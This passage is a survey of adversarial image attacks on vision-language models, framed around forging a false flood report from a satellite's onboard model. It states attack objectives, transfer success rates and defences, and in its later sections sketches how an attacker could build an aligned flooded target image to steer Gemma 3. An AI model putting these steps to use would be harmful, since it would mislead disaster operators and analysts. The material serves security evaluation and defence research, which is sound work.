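Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for such common features. They passed 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two VLMs, and compared how each model arranged the pictures relative to one another. The later layers of the encoders produced similar arrangements, which often matched best a little before the final layer, the one most attacks use. Their method, O-Attack, matches the target at several late layers at once.

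Using more encoders usually helps a good deal. When Fu and colleagues ran AttackVLM, a simple older attack, against InstructBLIP, an open VLM, the best single surrogate had a 22.0% success rate and five together had 42.0%. Against GPT-5-mini, though, the five together reached only 8.8%, while one of them alone reached 11.8%. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which covers attacks against the memory of AI agents, points out that a plain average can let one encoder dominate the gradient. Its attack gives more weight to whichever encoders have stopped making progress. Using different kinds of encoders also helps. When Zhao and colleagues added two models from outside the CLIP family to their surrogates, success against three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 percentage points.

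### Results on pictures from above

Fu and colleagues designed their attack, GeoThreat, for remote-sensing images. They reasoned that it should change both the overall layout and small local details, because a model depends on both to interpret these images. An encoder produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each patch. GeoThreat moves the whole-image embedding toward the target's, picks the half of the patches that matter most for the change, and moves their embeddings toward those of the corresponding parts of the target. Before every step, it randomly shuffles blocks of the image so that the result doesn't depend on one layout.

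The surrogates were five CLIP encoders of different sizes. For the main test, the researchers made 500 pairs of pictures from two land-cover collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU, with each pair showing two different types of land cover. They ran the attack in both directions and asked each VLM to describe the altered picture in one sentence. A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how similar that sentence was to the same VLM's description of the target picture. An attack succeeded if the score was above 0.5. With unaltered pictures, no model reached that score on any pair.

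The table gives success rates for UCM pictures altered to resemble SIRI-WHU ones, and for the reverse. M-Attack, the earlier method in the comparison, matches random crops of the altered picture and the one it is meant to resemble. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack and reports in its title over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

| Model | Designed for | M-Attack | GeoThreat |
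|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | General use | 46.6% / 60.8% | 88.0% / 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General use | 40.4% / 52.8% | 78.6% / 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General use | 21.8% / 36.4% | 73.2% / 80.8% |
| GeoChat | Remote sensing | 32.8% / 38.6% | 72.0% / 75.0% |
| TeoChat | Remote sensing | 42.0% / 56.0% | 70.8% / 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | General use | 11.8% / 20.4% | 50.0% / 70.6% |

GeoThreat's scores on GPT-5-mini show that M-Attack scored low because it was poorly suited to pictures taken from above, not because such pictures are hard to attack. Much of GeoThreat's improvement may come from the shuffling, which is a simple technique. When Fu and colleagues switched off the matching of patches, GeoThreat still reached 42.2% on GPT-5-mini in the harder direction. AttackVLM, which also matches only whole pictures, reached 8.8%. SSA-CWA, another older attack that shuffles blocks, reached 29.6%.

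GeoChat and TeoChat, which were specially trained for remote sensing, were easier to fool than GPT-5-mini. Fu and colleagues also found them more vulnerable than the general-purpose models in a second test, which involved sorting pictures from the AID collection into categories. That test used ten fixed pairs of categories. In one example, when a picture of a beach was altered to resemble a port, the models' attention shifted from the shoreline to the surface of the water.

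### From parking lots to floods

In another example, the model described a residential area as parking lots full of cars. The rates in the table are for swapping one type of land cover for another, so they may not apply to floods. A false report of a flood could be easier or harder to induce.

Making a model report a flood in an image of a dry town could be easier than making it describe houses as parking lots. A flooded town has much the same roofs and streets as a dry one, so the embedding may not have to move as far. The flood attack could also be harder, because the report has to mention the water, and the language model may still write only about roofs and streets.

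The usual way of scoring would hide that failure. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) also count a score above 0.5 as success, and they told their judge to award 0.5 to 0.7 for "Same subject but different perspectives or missing details". "A river town with brown fields" might get that score when compared with "a flooded river town", although it reports no flood. Even a description of an unaltered picture of the town might count as a success.

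Success rates also fall sharply as the cutoff rises. Kwak and colleagues' attack, SAGA, succeeded 68% of the time on average across four models with a cutoff of 0.3, 48% at 0.5, 36% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.8. The rate also depends on the judge. On GPT-5-mini, SAGA succeeded 41% of the time with the original judge, 29% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GeoThreat's rates would presumably fall similarly.

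These attacks also replace the whole scene, so a successful one would make the model describe the town in the target picture, perhaps including a bridge that the real town lacks. Other researchers have worked directly on the separate problem of adding water to an otherwise accurate description.

### Newer commercial models

SAGA alters a picture to make it more similar to a target sentence, rather than to a target picture. It uses the attention of an open VLM to find the regions that matter most in the source picture, changes those first, and then spreads outward. This takes about 81 seconds per picture. Kwak and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs with three CLIP surrogates and the same budget as GeoThreat. It succeeded 43% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but only 12% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

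That 12% reflects SAGA's limits more than the model's robustness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack that reached 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, versus 25.0% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It averaged 66.7% across five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. A low success rate shows only that one attack usually failed, and a better one may appear within months.

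Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on the most recent models in these studies. This version steadies the original attack by averaging the gradients from ten crops at each step. It succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but these rates use a cutoff of 0.3 and only 100 pairs of pictures. With 1,000 pairs, the rates for the two GPT models fell to 53% and 52%. Under a stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if the description contains every keyword that people had chosen for the target picture. On the 100 pairs, that success rate was 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The strongest models of autumn 2026 are therefore harder to steer precisely, but an attacker who can make several attempts has a fair chance.

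Two of the studies tested Gemma 3, the model that NAVI-Orbital ran in orbit. O-Attack succeeded against it 71.4% of the time, and SAGA succeeded against its 4-billion-parameter version 25% of the time. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Nie and colleagues compared the model's answer with its own description of the target picture, while Kwak and colleagues compared it with a fixed sentence. M-Attack, an older method, also scored higher in the first study (26.6%) than in the second (17%). Both teams used only CLIP surrogates, so neither needed access to Gemma 3's weights.

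Zhao and colleagues also altered overhead pictures from the PatternNet collection to resemble ordinary photographs. With the cutoff of 0.3, they succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o, 73% against Claude 3.7 and 97% against Gemini 2.5. So overhead pictures are not especially hard to disguise, at least from models of that generation and when the target is an everyday scene.

Attackers without access to a model's weights need fairly large pixel changes. O-Attack's average success rate over six commercial models fell from 81.4% at ε = 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at most 20% of the time against the GPT-6 models, even with the loose cutoff.

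More reasoning does not reliably protect a model from these attacks. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. Zhao and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture, sometimes noticed and inspected a suspicious area but still gave an answer close to the target. Both results make sense if the reasoning starts from embeddings that are already wrong.

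A detector on a satellite answers a narrower question than "What is in this picture?", but that may not protect it either. Nie and colleagues asked models whether photographs contained a named kind of unsafe content, such as violence. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe photographs before the attack and 9.1% after it. This attack hid real content, which for a satellite would mean a missed flood rather than a false report of one, but it still shows that a model can misread a picture when asked about something specific.

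Attacks can also work through ordinary chat websites, where the attacker has no control over how the company processes the picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing a picture of a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants. The attack was less successful at making the models describe a waterbird as scissors, though their descriptions shifted toward metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works.

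### Attacks with the model's own weights

The attacks so far change what the picture seems to show and leave the wording to the language model. An attacker who has the whole VLM can aim at the words directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, do this with an attack called VMA. They choose an output text and look for the change δ that makes it most probable:

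maximise P(y₁ | q, x + δ) · P(y₂ | q, x + δ, y₁) · … · P(yₗ | q, x + δ, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here q is the written prompt, x is the picture and y₁ to yₗ are the tokens of the chosen text. Each factor is the probability that the model writes the next token of that text, given the prompt, the altered picture and the tokens before it. The attacker computes the gradient from those probabilities back through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels. To induce a false flood report, the attacker could choose the text "The image shows severe flooding" and would not need a target picture.

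The ordinary update rule failed at this when Wang and colleagues tried it on LLaVA. They blame the long chain of probabilities, in which small errors at each step add up, and the abrupt effect of clipping. Their solution was to write each pixel value as

lower limit + σ(z) · (upper limit − lower limit)

where σ is a smooth function that always lies between 0 and 1. The attacker adjusts z freely and the pixel can never leave its budget, so there is nothing to clip. They also replaced the fixed steps with Adam, a standard training method that smooths the gradient over many steps and adapts the step size for each value.

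With these changes, VMA made four small open VLMs output the chosen text in about 90% of attempts. The test combined five prompts, ten pictures and ten output texts. One of the texts was the name of an academic conference, which had nothing to do with the pictures, so making a model report flooding would probably be no harder.

An attacker who has the weights also seems able to use much fainter changes. In another test, Wang and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests. Qwen2-VL complied with 1.7% of them when the picture was unaltered and 99.2% at ε = 4/255, a budget at which M-Attack-V2 mostly failed. The comparison is rough because the two attacks were tested on different models and tasks.

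This matters for satellites that run an open model such as Gemma 3. An attacker could test a picture on their own copy of the model and revise it until it worked, without sending the operator anything. Wang and colleagues did not test Gemma 3, and an attacker would still not know the operator's exact set-up. An attacker can allow for such unknowns by preparing a single change against many models at once. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which aims to stop students from using AI to solve exercises, does this with six open VLMs and random crops of the picture. It raises the average probability of a chosen response across all six, so it uses whole VLMs as surrogates, not only their encoders.

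An operator could keep part of the system private, for instance by retraining the language model on its own data, but a public encoder would still leave a weakness. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked VLMs through the encoder alone and reduced their scores on a range of tasks by 75.1% on average. This shows how to disrupt such a system but not how to make it report a flood, because the figure measures lost accuracy rather than success in producing a chosen false answer. Open weights also help the defender, since an operator can run all of these attacks on its own system before launch.

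### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to alter the picture slightly before the model reads it, to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern, but this helps little. Kwak and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered SAGA's average success rate over four models from 48% to 46%, and blurring lowered it to 41%. A method called DPS, which checks the model's answer about the whole picture against its answers about parts of it, lowered the rate to 24%.

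However, attackers can adapt. Kwak and colleagues had SAGA prepare its changes on randomly transformed copies of the picture, so that the changes would no longer depend on exact pixel values. The success rate rose to 53% against compression, 51% against blurring and 37% against DPS. The rate against compression was higher than the original attack achieved with no defence. An attacker who designed a method specifically against DPS might do better.

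Purification goes further than blurring. DiffPure, a well-known version, adds noise to the picture and then has an image generator remove it. The attacker's faint pattern should disappear along with the noise. Zhao and colleagues tried it against M-Attack-V2 on three older models:

| Model | No defence | Light purification | Strong purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 20% | 6% |
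| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 56% | 8% |

The strong setting comes closest to stopping the attack, but Zhao and colleagues note that it "approaches image regeneration". They did not report how well the models read clean pictures after purification, and errors on these could be a serious problem for satellite images. A generator that redraws a town might smooth away a narrow flooded street, or turn a dark shadow into water, causing a false report. The test also did not adapt the attack to purification. Earlier purification defences for image classifiers often turned out to be much weaker once attackers included the purifier in their calculations, so the 6% to 8% is probably too optimistic if the attacker knows about the defence.

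The other main approach is to train an encoder that small changes can't move very far. Robust CLIP, a 2024 method also known as FARE, does this by attacking the encoder during training. For each picture x, the training looks for the change that moves the embedding the most, and then adjusts the encoder to shrink that movement:

minimise over θ the quantity max ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f_CLIP(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

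Here θ stands for the weights of the new encoder f_θ, f_CLIP is the original encoder, and the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. The new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so engineers can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model.

Adversarially training the encoder can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several encoders on a test with the same three parts as POPE, a benchmark that asks whether named objects are in a picture. A VLM scored 87.1 on average with ordinary CLIP and 78.3 with Sim-CLIP, a successor to Robust CLIP. Combining CLIP with AdvXL, a family of much larger encoders adversarially trained on far more data, avoided this loss, scoring 87.2 or 87.5 depending on the encoder's size.

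The same paper reports that its approach held up against attacks prepared on a mixture of ordinary encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. The test doesn't show how the VLM would fare against an attack prepared on the robust encoder itself, and the judge checked only whether the VLM still recognised the main object. Robustness also depends on the size of the changes. The Sim-CLIP version in the comparison was built to resist changes of up to 4/255, and GeoThreat uses four times that.

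A lower score on a test like POPE is especially worrying for a flood detector, because a false flood report is the same kind of mistake as reporting an object that isn't there. If a robust encoder raised the false positive rate from 2% to 3%, the operator in the earlier example of 10,000 scenes would get about 100 more false alarms, probably far more than any attacker would cause. Pairing CLIP with AdvXL might avoid this if the result holds for satellite images, but the satellite would then have to run a second, very large encoder on a computer that can already overheat within a minute.

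## Altered images that add one thing that is not there

A false flood report is easier to believe if everything else in it is true. Suppose the report on the dry river town mentions the stone bridge, the grid of streets and the sports ground, but adds that brown water covers the streets nearest the river. An analyst with a map will find all three landmarks in the right place. The attack of Fu and colleagues swaps the whole scene, so the analyst could use the same map to spot the false report it induces.

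The attacker therefore needs the model to report the water and still describe everything else as before. Many studies of pixel attacks score only how much of the target appears in the answer.

*ADVEDM* (2025), a paper on VLMs that drive cars and control robot arms, shows why an attack needs to leave the rest of the scene intact. In one example, an older attack made a driving model mistake a road for a plate of fruit and a cat, and the model responded that it could make no relevant decision. The paper's own attack added only a pedestrian. The model still detected the green traffic light but output a decision to brake. Software that handles satellite reports might likewise reject a description of the wrong place but accept a description of the right town with water added.

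### Why it is hard to change only one thing

Adding one thing to an image without changing the rest is hard mainly because the image encoder mixes information between patches. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large entries tied to the overall scene dominate the patch embeddings in one version of CLIP. An attacker who pushes one patch toward "water" therefore disturbs the rest of the scene too. M-Attack succeeded less than 10% of the time when it had to change three chosen things at once.

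V-Attack targets a different set of numbers, called values. In each attention layer, a patch's value is a list of numbers holding the information it passes to other patches. In the last layer, these values depend less on the overall scene than the patch embeddings do. V-Attack finds the patches whose values match a word such as "dog", then changes the pixels so that those values match "cat" instead.

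A judge scored the attacks on 300 everyday photographs, giving 1 for a complete swap, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. V-Attack averaged 0.567 across four models when they described the picture, compared with 0.450 for M-Attack. It scored 0.534 on GPT-5 and 0.263 on Claude 4. A score of 0.534 could mean complete success on about half the pictures or partial success on nearly all of them, so these scores are not ordinary success rates.

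V-Attack swaps one thing for another, which may work better for faking a flood than adding an object would. Flooded fields and streets look like water from above, so an attacker could try to swap "field" for "floodwater".

Adding an object is not always harder than replacing one, though. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, measured the two separately in a white-box attack on Qwen3-VL. They altered one picture in each of 469 pairs of everyday photographs until its visual tokens resembled those at the same positions in the other. Then they asked the model to name the main object and to say whether the target and original objects were each present. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target as the main object, said it was present and said the original was not.

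| Perturbation budget | Model confirmed the target | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The new object usually appears well before the old one goes away. Some pictures may have contained the target from the start, since the researchers paired them by main subject. But only 35% of the answers confirmed it at 2/255, so this can't explain most of the 80.6%. Adding an object is the easier task if the attacker only needs the model to answer "yes" to a question about flooding, but it becomes hard when the attacker also wants to decide what stays.

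In between, the model often merges the two pictures into one plausible scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. When they altered a photograph of a dog to match one of a cat, the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's picture. A false flood report needs this kind of mixture, with the water from one picture and the town from the other. But the attack doesn't control which details come from which picture, and in a video test the model named a banana that was in neither clip.

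The same study tested an attack aimed at the model's words, much like VMA in the previous section. Its rate of complete replacement stayed at about 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, largely because the model kept reporting the original object. This would not be a drawback for an attacker who wants the model to keep reporting the town. However, when asked for a free description, the model usually did not make the target its main object. An attack prepared on "Is there a flood?" might therefore fail if the satellite's prompt is only to summarize the scene.

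### Making the change in a second picture first

An attacker can try to change one detail of what a model reports, and leave the rest intact, by preparing a target picture that differs from the original only in that detail. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proposes this method because attacks that aim at a word distort the rest of the scene. In one example, the goal was to make a model report a safety helmet in place of a number in a photograph of a person. The older attack pushed the picture's embedding toward the word "helmet", and because helmets are usually worn on heads, the model then reported that the person's head was visible when it was not.

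Their method has three steps. A segmentation model finds the object to replace and marks its outline. An image generator fills the outline with the new object, leaving the surroundings alone. Then the attacker returns to the original picture and changes its pixels slightly, so that its patch embeddings match those of the edited copy. Leaving out some random rotations and flips, the attacker solves

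minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(xₑ)‖ − μ ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here xₑ is the edited copy, E gives the patch embeddings, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The first term pulls the altered image toward the edited copy, and the second pushes it away from the original. The weight μ is 0.3, so the pull counts for more than the push.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with 100 pictures and 1,001 questions. The object should change the answer to about half of the questions and not affect the rest. An answer counted as a success if it was at least as close to the answer for the edited copy as to the one for the original. At ε = 16/255, the method succeeded on 76.8% of the questions by a majority vote of five reference models, compared with 60.7% for the older attack.

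Those figures overstate how well both attacks work, because ties count as successes and many answers ought to be the same for both pictures. The weakest attack in the comparison scored about 31% at 4/255, so even an ineffective change earns a fair number of points. The improvement still looks real, and the questions rightly test whether the rest of the scene is preserved. Jang and colleagues replaced objects rather than adding them, but an attacker could use the same steps to paint water over a field.

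### Adding an object to one part of the picture

*ADVEDM* tests "semantic addition", which makes the model detect a new object while still detecting the ones already in the image. The attacker needs access to the target model's image encoder but not its language model. This is a realistic assumption for a satellite running Gemma 3, whose encoder is public.

The attacker picks a region of background, 100 by 100 pixels in the main tests, and uses an image generator to draw the new object alone. The attack then changes the original picture in three ways at once. It moves the whole-image embedding toward an even mix of the original image's embedding and the new object's. It makes the patches in the chosen region resemble those of the new object and raises the encoder's attention to them, since plain background usually gets little. It also keeps all the other patches close to what they were, allowing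 for that shift in attention.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 everyday photographs and five open VLMs, at ε = 8/255. An attempt succeeded if the new object appeared in the model's description. They also used a language model to list the objects in the descriptions before and after the attack, and measured what share of the original objects remained. The attack succeeded 70.2% of the time, and the descriptions kept 71.6% of the original objects. Three earlier attacks succeeded 74% to 85% of the time but kept only 11% to 19% of the objects. Without the step that holds the other patches in place, the share of objects kept fell to about 40%.

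A change of strength 4/255 was too weak for the attack to work well, but changes of 12/255 or more damaged the rest of the scene. An attacker who replaces the whole picture doesn't face that upper limit.

The attack also succeeded less often when the researchers prepared it without the target's own encoder. They used four other encoders and tested the attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success fell by about 30 percentage points, to roughly 40%, even though they had doubled the budget. That rate still matters to an operator, because an attacker could prepare several pictures.

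A flood would probably be harder to add than a pedestrian or a cup, which fit into a patch of empty background. A flood may cover most of the picture, and it runs between the buildings that the attacker wants to keep. A small pool beside the river would be easier to add, but it might not count as a flood.

### Pictures redrawn to suggest an object

The attacks described so far allow only a small change to each pixel. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) drops that limit and redraws the picture. The new version looks natural and does not contain the target object, but it includes hints that make a model report one. In one example, a banana's redrawn stem resembled the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife on the plate.

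GHOST starts from the CLIP embedding of an ordinary photograph, c₀, and searches for a nearby embedding c that solves

minimise −log P("Yes" | q, Π(c)) + λ₁ cos(c, t) + λ₂ ‖c − c₀‖²

Here q is the question of whether the object is in the picture, and t is the embedding of text that describes the object. The first term makes the model more likely to answer "Yes". The λ₁ term keeps the image embedding from simply encoding the object, and the λ₂ term keeps that embedding close to the original photograph. Π is a small network that converts a CLIP embedding into visual tokens for the model under attack. This saves a great deal of computing because GHOST doesn't have to generate a picture at every step.

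Once the probability of "Yes" is high enough, an image generator produces a picture from the new embedding. It starts from a partly noised version of the original, which preserves the layout. An object detector then discards any picture in which it finds the object. The whole process takes about ten seconds per picture on one data-centre processor.

The researchers chose ten kinds of object, such as knives, boats and clocks, and for each took 1,000 photographs of related scenes without the object. They first removed every photograph in which the model already reported the object. Before any alteration, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly reported the object in about 6% of the 10,000 photographs and LLaVA-1.6 in about 12%, though the labels may have missed a few real objects.

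GHOST then made misleading versions of 29.9% of the remaining photographs for Qwen2.5-VL, 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model that reasons before answering. The abstract gives a rate of about 1% for earlier discovery methods. In the paper's own test, the closest earlier method, DASH, found 57 misleading pictures for Qwen2.5-VL among 118,000 photographs, or about 0.05%. But DASH's last step is to look for existing photographs that mislead a model, and its developers built it to search billions of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about which attack is better.

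Pictures made to fool Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6% of the time. These rates appear to cover only the pictures that had already fooled Qwen2.5-VL. If so, about one starting photograph in five would yield a picture that fools both Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. It is therefore only weak evidence that an object is there if a second model also reports it.

To check that the object was absent, 40 people looked at samples of the pictures and cast about 3,200 votes. They saw no target object in 89% of the votes on pictures made for LLaVA-1.6 and 86.3% of those on pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL. The remaining votes may mean that some pictures did show something like the object, or they may be mistakes, since the same people missed the object in about 9% of votes on control pictures that contained it. Either way, most of these pictures mislead models far more than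 they mislead people.

A flood version of GHOST might darken a field or give a road a wet sheen without showing standing water. The most relevant evidence is a small extra test in which GHOST got the model to accept statements about how things look or relate, such as "the boat is near the shore", 32.2% of the time. "The river has left its banks" is a similar statement. However, the test did not use the object detector, and some of the new pictures may have made the statements true.

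GHOST has other limits as an attack on a satellite. It tests models with yes-or-no questions, and a model that answers "yes" when asked about a knife may not mention one in a free description. It also redraws the whole picture, so anyone who compares the result with the original file will see the difference.

The same pictures can also help repair a model. Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL further on GHOST pictures, together with generated pictures that did contain the objects, so that it would not just learn to say "no". Its score on the object test POPE rose from 88.7 to 93.2. Its accuracy on general questions barely changed (89.5 to 89.4), and its caption score fell slightly, from 72.8 to 71.5. They call this a toy experiment, and POPE measures ordinary errors rather than resistance to a new round of GHOST. For a flood detector, fewer ordinary errors might matter more. An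 operator could try the same training with dry scenes that look flooded.

### Making a model invent more

*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model add false details, although the attacker does not choose what they are. It exploits attention sinks, tokens that receive a very large share of the attention from later tokens. Attention sinks are often commas, full stops or other tokens with little meaning, which made up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5.

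An attention sink tends to appear where a description starts to depart from the picture. The researchers trace this to training examples generated by GPT-4 and similar models, which begin with what the picture shows and end with general remarks, tiny details or associations. A model trained on these examples learns the same two-part structure. The sink between the two parts holds a rough summary of the picture and the text so far, and the model relies on that summary instead of using the picture itself.

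The attack strengthens these sinks. The attacker has a surrogate VLM describe the picture, then finds the token in the description whose internal representation is closest to the average over the whole input. The attacker then makes small pixel changes so that later tokens attend more to that token and its representation moves closer to the average. The attacker repeats this many times, with a new description at each step.

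The researchers prepared and tested the attack on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, and tried it on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. To measure hallucinations, they gave GPT-4 a set of human-checked facts about each picture and had it judge each sentence of the description. They reported the share of sentences and of words that contained something false.

The attack modestly increased the share of false sentences in the models' descriptions. In LLaVA-1.5, the share rose from 59.6% to 65.1% at ε = 8/255. The largest rise in an undefended model was in Shikra, from 53.0% to 63.9%, with images prepared on LLaVA-1.5. Random noise sometimes had nearly as large an effect. In MiniGPT-4, it raised the share from 58.1% to 63.4%, compared with 64.6% for the attack's best result. These older models' descriptions already contained so many false sentences without an attack that there was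 limited room for an increase.

The attack did more damage to some models with defences. OPERA, which penalises attention sinks, had lowered MiniGPT-4's share of false sentences to 43.7%, but the attack raised it to 60.8%. Stopping the description before a sink appears reduced hallucinations but also cut the average length by 45% and the quality score by 64%. A satellite that sends down one category and one sentence could probably accept that loss.

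The attack's main weakness for someone who wants a false flood report is that it doesn't target a particular error. In one example, it made the model describe a man at breakfast as a woman. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), which distorts pictures with wrinkle-like patterns, reports similarly haphazard additions, such as a parked car in a picture of a fighter jet and a guitar in a street scene with a bus. A model that invents details about a picture of a riverside town may well mention high water occasionally, but the attacker would have to rely on luck.

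### What a flood version would need

To add a flood to the dry town with the more precise methods, the attacker would want a picture of the same town under water, lined up with the original. If the town has flooded before, a real satellite image may exist. Otherwise an image generator could make one. *Generating Physically-Consistent Satellite Imagery for Climate Visualizations* (2021) describes a system that draws coastal floods to match the extent predicted by an expert flood model, so that officials can see what a flood would look like. In *FlowForm*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator that uses equations for shallow water to avoid putting floods in implausible places, and collected pairs of satellite images from before and after disasters. *FlowForm* is meant to help train better flood detectors, but both systems produce the kind of target picture an attacker would need.

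With such a pair, the attacker could use Jang and colleagues' method to make the dry picture's embeddings match those of the flooded one. If the water covered a quarter of the picture, about 64 of Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens would have to change. The other 192 would already be close to their targets, though not identical, because the encoder mixes information between patches. This is a much smaller change than making a picture of a town match one of a parking lot.

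An attacker with a convincing forged picture of the flooded town could submit that instead. The faint pixel change is better mainly when someone compares the submitted picture with the original or another image of the town, and would notice painted water but not a faint pattern.

No published study seems to have added a flood to pictures of dry places and counted how often a VLM reported it. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) comes close by attacking models with images from FloodNet, a collection of aerial photographs taken after a hurricane. But the question in its example is how many buildings there are. After the attack, Qwen2.5-VL answered that there were none and described a white, cloud-like shadow where they should have been.

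A proper test would show the model three versions of each scene: the dry original, the same picture with the faint change, and the edited copy with visible water. The attack would count as successful only if the model reported no flood in the original, reported one in the altered picture, and still described the right town. The edited copy would show whether the attack had a suitable target to imitate. If the model misses a flood that is plainly visible, an attack that imitates that picture is unlikely to work.

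## Objects, heat patterns and false measurements at the sensor

The pixel attacks described so far assume someone can alter the image file between the camera and the model, which few people can do on a satellite. An outsider who wants a false flood report for the dry town may have to change what the camera records instead, by putting something on the ground, heating or cooling a surface, or tampering with a measuring instrument.

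An attacker who places something in the scene loses most of the control that pixel attacks rely on, because they can no longer set 2.4 million pixel values one by one. The air, the lens, sensor noise and software resizing all affect how it appears in the image, and each can remove the detail that an attack needs.

A pattern can resemble something in nature, such as haze or warm air, even if nobody could make it. Some studies call a pattern physical because of this resemblance, but a real attacker would have to produce that exact pattern, in the right place and at the right strength, while the satellite passes over.

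### A heat pattern in infrared images

Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work at night and through fog and smoke. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AirflowAttack*, attacked VLMs that interpret infrared images taken from above. Their pattern looks like turbulent warm air and is universal, meaning that they computed it once and added it to every image.

Leaving out a final clipping step, the pattern is

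δ = ε · tanh(aP + rR) · G

Here P is a fixed picture of simulated airflow and R is a smooth correction that the attacker adjusts. The numbers a and r set the strength of each. G is a mask that fades the pattern out where the airflow is weak, and the tanh function, which always lies between −1 and 1, keeps every change within the budget ε. The correction starts as a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, so the attacker tunes only 1,025 numbers, including a. (The paper gives the total as 325, which seems to be a slip.)

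Su and colleagues tuned the pattern on one CLIP encoder that they had trained further on infrared images. The tuning lowers the encoder's confidence in its initial prediction while keeping the pattern similar to the simulated airflow. They then tested the pattern on 9,720 images and five encoders. It changed the predicted scene in 48.5% of cases on average, ranging from 38.3% for the largest encoder to 54.2% for the encoder used in tuning. Four untuned patterns (synthetic turbulence, stripes, hot and cold blocks, and sensor drift) averaged between 27.7% and 37.0%.

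Any changed label counts as a success here. In the paper's examples, an island becomes a church and farmland becomes a building, and neither is a hazard. If the encoder's first answer was wrong, even a change to the right one would count. The limit on pixel changes is also large, at 100/255, over six times what GeoThreat used. When Su and colleagues lowered it to 20/255, the average success rate was only 12.9%. However, most pixels change by far less than the limit. In one set of test cases, the average change was 1.7% of the brightness range, less than half the average for any untuned pattern.

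The same pattern also misled six VLMs. The largest relative drop in their accuracy at naming the scene was 38.2%, from 23.7% to 14.6%, so that model was usually wrong even without the pattern. Untuned patterns often reduced accuracy about as much. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 35.2% to 21.8% with AirflowAttack, and to between 20.9% and 22.0% with the other four patterns.

Under attack, some models also treated the pattern as real thermal evidence, describing temperature gradients and signs of convection that the original image did not contain. Qwen2.5-VL's score for identifying heat cues rose from 86.6% to 94.4%, which Su and colleagues read as the model becoming more confident in a wrong analysis. This result is the most relevant to false reports of fire because the invented evidence is about heat. However, the score fell in four of the six models, and the four untuned patterns also raised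 Qwen2.5-VL's score to about 94%, so it may simply mention heat more often when an infrared image is untidy.

Su and colleagues added the pattern to the images digitally, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that heat sources could produce it. They take its correlation of 0.893 with simulated airflow as a sign that this is feasible. That seems too hopeful, since the correlation measures only how much the pattern looks like airflow. To create it for real, someone would have to warm and cool a whole landscape to match a fixed picture, lined up with the camera's frame. If the image's brightness range stood for 40°C, the largest changes allowed would be nearly 16°C. Looking like airflow didn't make the attack stronger either. The success rate in a smaller test was 47.9% with the requirement to resemble airflow and 48.0% without it. (Other researchers have imitated clouds, in order to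 make a system retrieve the wrong evidence.)

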